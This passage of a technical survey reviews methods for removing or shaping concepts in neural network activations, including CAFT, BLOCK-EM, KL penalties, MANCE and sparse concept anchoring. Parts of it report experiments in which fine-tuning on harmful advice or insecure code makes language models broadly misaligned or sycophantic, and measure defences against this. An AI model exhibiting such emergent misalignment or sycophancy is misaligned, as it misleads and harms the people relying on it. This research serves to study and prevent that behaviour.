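where the sum covers only the marked features. This removes less than a projection does. A projection deletes everything along dⱼ, but the subtraction deletes only the part that the autoencoder attributes to feature j. Medical information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct passes through untouched, as does any trace of a template that it missed.

Unlike CAFT, this method keeps the subtraction in the deployed model, so the later layers never receive a signal that was absent in training. It also freezes the layers before the subtraction, so the meaning of the features cannot drift. The corrected networks predicted deaths better than the same networks with ordinary fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't show whether switching off the subtraction would have removed the improvement.

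### When the concept returns by another route

CAFT prevents a model from using certain directions, but doesn't determine what the model learns instead. Casademunt and colleagues note that the model could learn a different unwanted solution that nobody anticipated. It could also use the same concept in a form that the removed subspace doesn't cover. A flat subspace may miss part of a concept whose activations lie along a curve, so some erasure methods follow the curve.

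Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, observed a return of this kind, though with a penalty rather than a projection. They selected 20 sparse-autoencoder features by their effects. Strengthening a selected feature (or weakening it, for some) had to make a normal model misaligned, and the reverse change had to improve a misaligned one. For features that promote misalignment, the penalty is

λ Σⱼ max(0, zⱼ − zⱼ⁰)²

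where zⱼ⁰ is the feature's strength in a frozen copy of the original model. It penalises only increases, so existing uses of a feature cost nothing. For features that suppress misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases.

The features came from a model trained on bad financial advice, but they also worked for other kinds of data. The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains. Performance on the narrow task fell by about 4% in relative terms, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. This is better than Nadaf's result on a similar task, in which the model must learn to give bad advice in only one domain.

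With more passes through the data, however, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, so a short training run can make a removal look more complete than it is. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment also returned when the layers after the penalised one were frozen, so it did not depend on those layers learning to work around the penalised layer. It disappeared when they replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's while the model generated its answers, which showed that the signal was already present at that layer. A new search of the layer found other features that could produce misalignment, and penalising both sets of features kept the rate of misalignment lower.

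Dreyer and colleagues froze the layers up to the penalised one in image classifiers. That isn't possible here, because the penalty works by changing those layers.

### Using extra examples of good behaviour

Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that examples of the wanted behaviour are probably more effective against emergent misalignment than CAFT, if they are available. It is less obvious how best to use a small number of them. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved elsewhere with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing these into the training data did not help. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task.

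Two other methods use the examples to hold the model near its starting point. The loss has the form

L_task + βD

where D measures, on the alignment examples only, how far the model has moved from the original. In a KL penalty, D is the divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities. In a representation constraint, it is the average squared difference between their activations at every layer. On the medical data, the KL penalty gave one of the two best trade-offs between the narrow task and general alignment. The other came from training on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.

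Azarbal and colleagues also built a task with a perfect spurious cue. They trained a small model, Gemma-2b, to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which users sometimes proposed an answer. The proposed answer was always correct, so agreeing with the user was always right, and the model began to confirm false claims, including medical ones. The alignment examples showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. Both the KL penalty and the representation constraint looked promising. Removing the part of each task gradient that lay along the gradient for the alignment examples gave the best trade-off, but results varied widely between runs.

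Kaczér and colleagues compared methods on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They computed the KL penalty on the fine-tuning data instead of on separate alignment examples. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to be evil during training and removes it afterwards. "Selected examples" are ordinary helpful answers, equal to 5% of the training data, chosen because misaligned models assign them much lower probability than an aligned model does. The table averages the results for Qwen2.5-7B over the four datasets. A good method should lower the values in the first column without lowering those in the second.

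| Method | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the trained domain | Incoherent on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Random helpful examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

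Using selected examples was the only method that nearly eliminated general misalignment and kept the narrow behaviour without making the model less coherent. Preventative steering reduced misalignment slightly more but also suppressed over a third of what the model was supposed to learn. A penalty on changes in activations, computed on the fine-tuning data, had almost no effect on misalignment. The figures come from single training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

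The methods also differed on harmless tasks. In one, the model had to learn new meanings for arithmetic symbols. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the versions with changed symbols, while the KL penalty kept accuracy at 0% or 1%. A penalty on the fine-tuning data directly penalizes any change from what the model already does on that data, so it leaves less room to learn than a penalty on separate examples. Yet the KL penalty slightly improved accuracy on questions in Faroese, so it doesn't block all new learning.

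Preventative steering did worst when the model learned mathematics by trial and error, with rewards for good answers. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. When an evil vector was added during training, accuracy stayed at 66% with a weak vector and dropped to 38% with a strong one. In this kind of training the model produces its own examples, so steering changes the training data as well as what the model learns from it.

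Alignment examples also have to resemble the situations where the fault appears. In Azarbal and colleagues' divisor task, only examples about divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers about divisors. Using alignment examples therefore requires some idea of where a model will go wrong, and CAFT is meant to work without that information.

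## Erasing a concept along the manifold of natural activations

CAFT removes a flat subspace from a language model's activations. If a concept's activations lie along a curve, the subspace has to be large enough to contain the whole curve, and removing it also removes anything else the model stores in those dimensions. A method called MANCE instead edits each activation only in directions in which natural activations (those produced by ordinary inputs) vary.

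### Concepts that follow curves

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate which day comes a given number of days after another.

Activations for other concepts form other shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity. The activations for temperatures and ages formed smooth curves, while those for colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as a second dimension.

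The activations that represent a model's estimate of a statistic can follow a curve too. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) fed Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random whole numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a strongly curved path. A linear classifier trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 did worse the further along the path they applied it, so no single concept direction represents "a higher mean" everywhere on the path.

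### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether such curves matter when someone changes an activation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then took 50 points between one day and another, either along the curve or along a straight line, and replaced the model's activation with each point in turn.

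Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Tuesday and Friday are then 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, where there are no natural activations. The midpoint of the arc between them is on the circle, between Wednesday and Thursday.

The model's answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the line it jumped between non-neighbouring days. Near the middle of the line, an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any of the days. Wurgaft and colleagues added up how far the outputs strayed from the model's natural ones along the path, so a lower total means more natural outputs.

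| Concept | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line does.

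Sarfati and colleagues found a side effect that matters more for erasure. When they steered the model in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards one of 700, they changed the spread of its predictions as well as the mean. By the time the mean reached 500, the predictions were spread much more widely than they should have been. Steering along the curve mostly kept the original spread.

These experiments do not prove that the activations form continuous surfaces, because a curve through seven averages looks smooth whatever lies between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the ring of weekdays for this reason. It compares the activations for all seven days after the same preceding text, to test whether activations that seem to lie between two days have moved around the ring or have only been shifted by the context. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*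 (2026) describes natural activations as lying in separate basins and suggests that later layers pull disturbed activations back into them. The steering results are compatible with this account, because a path through neighbouring basins would also produce the days in order.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, say they are claiming only that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold can be learned, not that a true one exists. Their method learns a map of activation space in which distances match differences between the model's outputs. It doesn't need labelled averages or prior knowledge of whether the concept is a loop or a line. By the same measure of naturalness, it did better than the fitted curve on weekdays and months, but worse on letters and ages.

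All of this concerns concepts with a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether more abstract concepts, such as refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), have a similar shape.

### How sparse autoencoders divide up a curve

Casademunt and colleagues took some of CAFT's directions from sparse autoencoders. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder's features can represent a curve:

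- In capture, the same small group of features reconstructs every point. For the weekdays, the group's directions would span the plane of the circle.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, such as Wednesday, and is silent elsewhere.
- In dilution, many redundant features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a curve well took far more features than the curve has dimensions. Features responded to short stretches of the curve or to parts that repeat along it. On the curve for calendar years, some features tracked the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, while others indicated the decade.

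The shape is therefore still there, but spread over features that look unrelated. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is why steering with a single feature is often unreliable. The spread also complicates removal, because deleting the one feature recognised as "Wednesday" may leave the rest of the week intact, along with other features that partly cover Wednesday.

Looking at which features tended to be active together, or to exclude each other, worked better for grouping them than comparing their directions, which did not reveal which ones belonged together. It also revealed a curve that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts.

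### Linear erasure

MANCE builds on simpler methods that remove a concept with one fixed linear operation. The earlier example shows how they differ. In it, a layer stores s + n and n, where s is the collar feature and n is the brightness of the room.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced INLP, which trains a new linear classifier in each round and projects out its direction. One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each partly predict the concept. In the example, the first classifier uses (1, −1), since the difference between the two numbers is s. Projecting out this direction leaves n + s/2 in both positions. This value still predicts collars, so the second round removes it too, leaving no information about brightness.

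*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead uses a single projection to remove the difference between the two class averages. In the example, this leaves (0, n) and keeps the brightness intact. On word representations, one projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

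*LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest edit that leaves the activations uncorrelated with the concept. For a concept with two values, it comes to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction estimates how much of the concept x contains, using the weights Σ⁻¹δ of a linear classifier. The edit then subtracts that amount along δ. LEACE therefore uses a classifier-based direction to detect the concept and a pattern-based direction to remove it. In the example, the classifier again finds s exactly, and subtracting it from the first number leaves (n, n).

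No linear classifier can predict the concept after this edit, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear one may still succeed. Suppose a number is 0 for people with bare necks and −1 or +1, equally often, for people with collars. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but the square of the number is 0 for bare necks and 1 for collars.

Nonlinear methods therefore train a neural network as the classifier. IGBP, the method in *Shielded Representations* (2023), moves each activation along the classifier's gradient to a point where the classifier can no longer tell which class it belongs to. Nothing in the method keeps the edited activation close to natural ones. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a classifier trained to detect one concept puts some weight on other features even under favourable conditions,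 so the gradient is also likely to involve other concepts.

### The steps of MANCE

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) proposes the Manifold Constraint Hypothesis, which predicts that, among edits that affect the target concept equally, those that stay on the manifold of natural activations damage other concepts less. This would be useful because nobody can list all the concepts that an activation contains, but natural activations are easy to collect.

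The method works on a stored set of activations with labels for the concept:

1. Train a small neural network f, called a probe, to predict the concept from the activations.
2. For each activation x, find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited activations.
3. Subtract the neighbours' average from each neighbour and apply a singular value decomposition to the results. This gives the directions v₁, v₂, … in which the neighbours vary most, and singular values σ₁, σ₂, … that measure how much they vary along each. The top few directions approximate the tangent space at x.
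4. Scale the probe's gradient at x to length 1 and call it u. Keep only its components in the tangent space, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more:

   d = Σⱼ σⱼ(vⱼ · u)vⱼ

5. Scale d to length 1, call it û, and subtract part of x's component along it:

   x′ = x − λ(x · û)û

The factor λ is the largest value up to 64 that moves x by at most a tenth of its average distance to its neighbours.
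6. Repeat from step 2 for 60 rounds, and train a new probe every eight rounds, since a new one may find traces that the old one missed.

The Manifold Tangent Classifier also estimated tangents with a singular value decomposition, but penalised a network's response along them. MANCE trains only the probe and uses the tangents to restrict the edits.

### One step in numbers

Let x = (3, 1, 2), and let its four nearest neighbours be (5, 1, 2), (1, 1, 2), (3, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 2). All five points have 2 as their third coordinate, so locally the manifold is a flat sheet at height 2. We subtract the neighbours' average, which is x, from each neighbour and get (±2, 0, 0) and (0, ±1, 0). The singular values are √8 ≈ 2.83 along the first axis, √2 ≈ 1.41 along the second and zero along the third. We keep the first two directions.

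Suppose the probe's gradient, scaled to length 1, is u = (2, 3, 6)/7. Most of it points off the sheet. Keeping the first two components and multiplying them by the singular values gives components in the ratio 4 to 3, so û = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The component of x along û is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. The average distance to the neighbours is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. Since x may move by at most a tenth of this, or 0.15, λ = 0.15/3 = 0.05.

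The table compares this with a step of the same length along the full gradient. The last row applies when the gradient has length 1 before scaling.

| | Step along the sheet | Step along the full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| New activation | (2.88, 0.91, 2) | (2.96, 0.94, 1.87) |
| Distance from the sheet | 0 | 0.13 |
| Drop in the probe's score | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The step along the sheet lowers the score only half as much, so hiding the concept takes more steps. The hypothesis is that these steps are still worth taking because each does less damage.

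### Results in 119 settings

Avitan and colleagues also tested two variants. MANCE+ applies LEACE first, which equalises the class averages. MANCE++ applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most, before the rounds of small edits begin. In the example of the collar values −1 and +1, this extra step would remove the number that LEACE left unchanged.

Of the 119 settings, 39 use text. They combine 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and three concepts to erase. Each concept comes with a control that should survive:

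- For gender, the control is the person's profession, as stated in short biographies.
- For sycophancy, it is which answer the text prefers.
- For the safety of a chatbot's answer, it is the answer's helpfulness.

The other 80 settings use pictures from CelebA, which the network CLIP turns into vectors. The researchers erased each of 40 attributes twice, once with the five attributes most correlated with it as controls and once with the five least correlated.

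Leakage is the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe on the edited activations, minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. Damage is the drop in accuracy on the controls. For each method, Avitan and colleagues report the round with the least leakage among those that keep damage below a limit. They appear to choose this round from results on the test data, which favours methods with many rounds over one-shot methods such as LEACE.

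The table shows average leakage for text, in percentage points, and how many of the 39 settings each method stayed within the limit in. Obliviator is a nonlinear method that Akbari and colleagues published in 2025. AmbCE++ is the comparison method that doesn't use the manifold.

| Method | Damage up to 1 point | Damage up to 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) |
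| IGBP | 9.5 (37) | 9.4 (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| AmbCE++ | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (38) | 1.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |

Each average covers only the settings where a method stayed within the limit, so a method can look better by failing on the hard ones. Obliviator stayed within the limit in only 13 settings, according to another table in the study, so its averages are hard to interpret. Even so, the MANCE variants clearly did best. Under the strictest limit, MANCE+ was the better of the two, leaking slightly less and staying within the limit more often. Applying MANCE after INLP or IGBP also reduced their leakage to below two points.

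The benefit depended on the concept. For sycophancy, equalising the averages and variances was already enough. For gender, this left the probe 14.8 points above guessing, and for safety 11.5 points. MANCE++ removed nearly all of the remaining gap. For gender, it reduced the probe to guessing in only 3 of the 13 models when damage had to stay below one point, but in 12 when damage could reach five points.

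These results cover only particular probes and controls, so a different probe might still detect the concept, and an edit could damage concepts that nobody tested. MANCE is also slower than LEACE. It took about eight minutes for one model and concept, compared with four seconds for LEACE, and every new activation needs its own search for neighbours.

### The comparison with edits off the manifold

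AmbCE++ is meant to test the hypothesis directly. It uses the same preparation and kind of probe as MANCE++ but follows the full gradient, with λ fixed at 29.31, its average in MANCE++. AmbCE++ leaked more than MANCE++, and in 9 of the 39 text settings it never kept the damage below three points.

Avitan and colleagues attribute the difference to the manifold constraint, but the two methods also differ in how far they move each activation. The distance is λ times the size of the component being reduced, so the same λ can produce different distances. MANCE++ uses a large λ only when that component is small, and its cap keeps the movement short. AmbCE++ has no cap. In the worked example, the component along the full gradient is also 3, so the same update rule with λ = 29.31 would move the activation by 88 instead of 0.15. Moves of that size could damage the controls even if they stayed on the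 manifold. A fairer comparison would follow the full gradient but keep the cap, as in the last column of the worked example. The experiment shows that small, individually limited steps along the tangents work well, but it doesn't show how much the tangents contribute.

The measured dimensions don't clearly support the hypothesis either. Avitan and colleagues expect the constraint to help less as the manifold fills more of the space. Near any one activation, the data for sycophancy vary in about 34 to 53 dimensions, and those for gender in 365 to 461. Yet erasing sycophancy didn't require the manifold constraint, while erasing gender benefited greatly from it. Gender may have been harder to erase with linear methods, which leaves more room for any nonlinear method to improve on them.

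### When two concepts vary together

The hypothesis has a more basic limit, which it shares with tangent penalties on inputs. If the hair feature c and the collar feature s always agree, an edit that stays on the manifold can reduce s only by reducing c equally. Removing the collar feature while leaving the hair feature unchanged requires moving along (0, 1), which is off the manifold.

Exceptions help, but MANCE gives them little weight. Suppose that c and s vary continuously among an activation's neighbours, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The neighbours' standard deviation is then three times as large along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). If the probe's gradient is (0, 1), which points only along s (collars), weighting its components along these two directions 3 to 1 turns it into (1, 2). For each unit of s the edit removes, it also removes half a unit of c. Without the weighting,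 the gradient would stay at (0, 1), because (1, 1) and (1, −1) both lie in the tangent space.

The CelebA results show the effect of correlated controls. The table gives the leakage of MANCE++ with damage limited to three points.

| Attribute erased | Strongest correlation with a control | Leakage, correlated controls | Leakage, uncorrelated controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.80 (lipstick) | 37.3 | 0.0 |
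| Wearing lipstick | 0.82 (heavy make-up) | 35.0 | −0.3 |
| Mouth slightly open | 0.53 (smiling) | 10.3 | −0.3 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.24 (lipstick) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MANCE++ erased gender completely when the controls were unrelated to it, but left as much gender information as LEACE alone does when the controls included lipstick and make-up. For smiling, whose controls include high cheekbones, no round stayed within the limit.

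Part of this is unavoidable for any method. If two evenly split attributes have a correlation of 0.8, they agree in 90% of pictures, so anyone who can still recognise lipstick can guess the person's gender with 90% accuracy. No method can fully erase gender while keeping lipstick fully recognisable, whether or not it stays on the manifold. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes full erasure from a weaker goal, erasure within each class of the main task. Here, gender would be unpredictable both among people who wear lipstick and among those who don't. This goal leaves the information that lipstick gives about gender, but it requires labels for lipstick, which the Manifold Constraint Hypothesis was meant to make unnecessary.

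### Erased activations and the network that produced them

All of these tests train new classifiers on stored activations. They leave the original network unchanged and do not show how it would behave if its later layers received the edited activations. Those layers might undo some of the small edits if they pull disturbed activations back towards natural ones.

Leakage also measures something different from sensitivity. In the toy model 4c, collars can be predicted perfectly from the activation (c, s), but the output doesn't depend on them. Erasing s would reduce the leakage to zero without changing the model's answers. In c + 3s, however, LEACE estimated from photographs in which c and s are uncorrelated leaves (c, 0), which raises the score of a blonde person in a collar from −2 to 1. But the model still has a weight of 3 on collars, and it takes effect again as soon as the erasure stops.

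One could train the rest of the network on the erased activations, as Holstege and colleagues did with a new linear head. Whether the erasure can then be switched off, as in CAFT, depends on how it works. Take the layer that stores s + n and n, and suppose that the task is to predict the brightness n. Projecting out the difference of averages leaves (0, n), so a linear head trained from zero puts a weight of 1 on the second number. With the projection off, its output is still n. LEACE leaves (n, n), and the head puts a weight of 0.5 on each number. With LEACE off, the output becomes

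0.5(s + n) + 0.5n = n + 0.5s

and the head responds to collars, although it never received any information about them in training. The erasure therefore has to stay in place when the network is in use. For LEACE, that adds one fixed linear operation. For MANCE, it means keeping the original activations and searching them for neighbours each time a new input arrives.

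## Placing concepts in a chosen geometry during training

To erase a concept after training, a developer must first find where the network represents it, and the search can miss a part. The developer could avoid the search by choosing the location before training. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tried this with small networks that encode colours. They reserved an axis for red, trained the networks to represent red along it, and afterwards removed red by deleting the axis.

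### The terms of the loss

Their network is an autoencoder for colours. Its encoder turns the amounts r, g and b of red, green and blue light into an activation z of four or five numbers. Before passing z to the decoder, the network divides it by its length:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Every activation then lies on a sphere of radius 1, and the dot product of two activations is the cosine of the angle between them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus several terms that depend on ẑ.

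The separation term spreads the B activations in a training batch over the sphere:

[1 / (B(B − 1))] Σ (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰, summed over all i ≠ j

Because of the large exponent, it affects only pairs that point in almost the same or almost opposite directions. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds 0.37 to the sum, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.00003.

The other terms position a named concept. Let v be the direction chosen for the concept, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for red, and let D be a set of axes reserved for it.

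| Term | Formula | Effect | Examples it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − ẑ · v | Pulls towards v | Labelled ones |
| Subspace | Σ ẑᵢ² over axes outside D | Pulls into the axes in D | Labelled ones |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, ẑ · v) | Pushes away from v | All |
| Anti-subspace | Σ ẑᵢ² over axes in D | Pushes off the axes in D | All |

The subspace term is for concepts that have no single direction, such as hue, which runs round a circle.

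The labels are few and noisy, unlike those of concept bottleneck models, which usually need every concept labelled in every picture. Each time the network sees a colour, the colour receives the label "red" with probability

0.08 [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

Pure red gets the label 8% of the time, and an orange with r = 1, g = 0.5 and b = 0 gets it 0.8% of the time. About 83 of the 96,064 training samples, or 0.09%, got the label. The task was easier than this small share suggests because the samples are repeated draws from only 512 colours. The network saw each colour about 188 times, and pure red alone received about 15 of the labels. In a dataset with few repeats, 83 labels would cover a much smaller part of the concept.

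### Clearing an axis before filling it

The anchor term puts red on its axis but doesn't keep other colours off it. Cyan, the opposite of red, tends to settle at the other end. Fraser and Wielopolski reserve the axis for red by adding an anti-subspace term for the whole axis and an anti-anchor term for the direction −v.

The anti-subspace term pushes every colour off the axis, including red, so it works against the anchor. Suppose that pure red has a component t along the axis, and that the anchor and anti-subspace terms have weights λₐ and λₛ. Since the anchor applies to pure red only 8% of the time, the average penalty is

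0.08λₐ(1 − t) + λₛt²

If we ignore the other terms, this is smallest at t = 0.04λₐ/λₛ. With equal weights, red would end up at t = 0.04, almost entirely off its own axis. Bringing it to t = 1 would require an anchor weight 25 times the repulsion weight.

The loss weights therefore change during the 1,500 steps of training. The anti-subspace term starts strong, so the model arranges the colours in the remaining dimensions. From around step 200 the anchor dominates and pulls red into the empty axis, and by step 750 the anti-subspace term has fallen almost to zero. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights that worked well, even for the simpler experiments without repulsion. They tuned the schedules by hand while watching plots of the activations, which is feasible with five dimensions but would be much harder with thousands.

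### Removing red

Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. One, suppression, leaves the weights unchanged and projects out v while the finished network runs, whereas CAFT projects out directions during fine-tuning. If pure red lies exactly at v, the projection leaves a vector of zeros, and the decoder produces some default colour. If that colour is a medium grey, the mean squared error for red is (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²)/3 = 0.25.

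Deletion permanently sets to zero the weights that write to the axis and those that read from it. This takes effect before the network rescales the activation to length 1, so rescaling can amplify small values left on the other axes. Suppose the encoder's output for red is (5, 0.1, −0.05, 0). Deletion leaves (0, 0.1, −0.05, 0), and rescaling turns this into (0, 0.89, −0.45, 0), a full-strength signal for some other colour. If that colour is random, the expected error is 1/3.

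The table shows how much each intervention increased the error, which was 0.00 for every colour beforehand.

| Colour | Anchor only: suppression | Anchor only: deletion | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without repulsion, deleting the axis damaged cyan as much as red. Suppression, in the general form Fraser and Wielopolski give, acts only on activations that point towards v. Cyan's activation points away from v, so suppression spared it. With repulsion, deletion removed red and left the other listed colours intact. The network with repulsion also had a fifth latent dimension and an extra hidden layer in both the encoder and the decoder, so repulsion may not explain all of the improvement.

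For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski chose the network reported here from 60 trained from different random starts. They kept the networks with the best trade-offs between three measures of quality, then picked the most selective. They measured selectivity by R², the share of the variation in error that a colour's similarity to red explains. The chosen networks scored 0.99 for suppression and 0.98 for deletion. Over all 60 runs, suppression averaged 0.95 ± 0.02 and deletion 0.86 ± 0.15, so suppression is reliable, but deletion depends heavily on the random start. According to his progress reports on the Manifund funding page *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, Fraser later solved this problem by specifying what the network should produce in place of the deleted colour.

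According to the same page, geometry can be used to calculate a bound on an intervention's side effects before running it. The calculated values are better described as estimates, because they assume that the decoder behaves in a particular way. The measured errors for red, 0.284 and 0.343, both exceeded the "theoretical bounds" of 0.25 and 0.333.

The method also worked for hue. Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to two axes, where the colours formed a wheel, and then deleted both axes. The error rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, and stayed at zero for black, grey and white. Colour is a favourable test, though, because it has a simple geometry of its own. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, an earlier post about the method, acknowledges this and notes that concepts in language may lack such a geometry.

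### Anchoring red in a transformer

Fraser has since worked with small transformers, the type of network behind language models. These transformers learn to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". The colour names are arbitrary symbols to the network, so it has to learn from the equations how the colours relate. With 216 colours, an ordinary small transformer solved nearly all of the equations it had not seen in training.

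Each label marks an equation as containing red without identifying which word is red. Labels for a language model would probably be equally vague, for example marking a whole paragraph as deceptive. Fraser concentrates the anchor's pull on the positions whose activations already lie nearest to it, because pulling equally on every word would also move words unrelated to red. In tests where either colour in an equation could trigger the label, the pull concentrated on the red one.

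With the anchor alone, red moved to its axis, but the other colours moved with it. Adding the anti-subspace term kept them away, though orange and similar colours stayed partly aligned with red, as they should. The anti-subspace term needed a schedule, because constant repulsion with the same total strength lost this gradation. The anchor did not need a schedule. The transformers mixed colours about as accurately as before.

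When Manifund published these results, Fraser had not yet tried to remove red from a transformer. Removal may be harder there than in an autoencoder, where everything passes through one small layer. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of the autoencoder work, raises the possibility that a transformer could bypass the intervention, for instance because one word's activation can receive information about red from another's.

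The closest alternative to anchoring is gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. It masks gradients so that training on chosen data updates only chosen parts of the network, while anchoring lets all the weights change and shapes the activations through the loss. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a language model's parameters so that developers can easily remove it after training.

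### Imposing a shape instead of a location

In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) fix how a concept's items lie relative to one another but leave the network to learn their location, which anchoring would fix. Interpretability research had found that language models represent weekdays and months on circles and numbers on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. Hong and colleagues asked whether a model would learn faster if training supplied such a shape. They aim to build up a useful ability rather than prepare a concept for removal.

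The loss, which they call a manifold prior, is

L_task + λ · average over chosen layers of [1 − CKA(H, F)]

where H contains the activations for the items, such as the numbers from 0 to 999, and F contains the coordinates each item should ideally have. To compute CKA (centred kernel alignment), subtract the average from each set of points and take the dot product of every pair of items. This gives one table of dot products for the activations, K_H, and one for the target, K_F. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

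CKA = ⟨K_H, K_F⟩ / (‖K_H‖ ‖K_F‖)

For example, the target might put the four seasons on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The dot product is then 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones.

| Arrangement in the network | CKA |
|---|---|
| The same circle, moved, rotated or enlarged | 1 |
| A line, with the seasons in order at −3, −1, 1 and 3 | 0.57 |
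| The circle with summer and autumn swapped | 0.5 |

The last row shows that the right shape is not enough, because each item also has to be at its own point on it.

For a number x, the helix target consists of the coordinates

cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with x/100

On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 47 fall on the same point, so a number's position encodes its last digit. Adding 3 rotates any number by 108 degrees, so a network can add by combining rotations. The rotation from multiplying by 3 depends on the starting number. For numbers up to 999, Hong and colleagues add a circle with T = 1,000 and replace x/100 with x/1,000.

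### Faster learning of addition

Hong and colleagues first trained models from scratch on 300 million tokens of text, 2% of which came from addition problems. The models used the tokenizer of OLMo-2, an open language model, which turns every number up to 999 into a single token, so a model has to learn that 47 consists of 4 tens and 7 units. In the smallest model, they applied the prior to the numbers in the problems at layers 2 and 4 of six, from 5% to 40% of the way through training. The table gives accuracy on unseen problems, averaged over all of training, with each version at its own best learning rate.

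| Model size (parameters) | Without prior | With prior |
|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 18.4% | 69.9% |
| 190 million | 29.1% | 78.5% |
| 505 million | 24.4% | 77.4% |

Accuracy averaged over training depends on how early a model learns as well as how accurate it becomes. When Hong and colleagues gave the smallest model four times as much text, it passed 90% accuracy both with and without the prior, and the prior's lead shrank to 16.5 points. The correct geometry matters more than adding an extra loss. With the same learning rate, the helix raised the smallest model's average by 62.0 points, while a shuffled helix, which assigns the same points to the wrong numbers, lowered it by 1.8 points.

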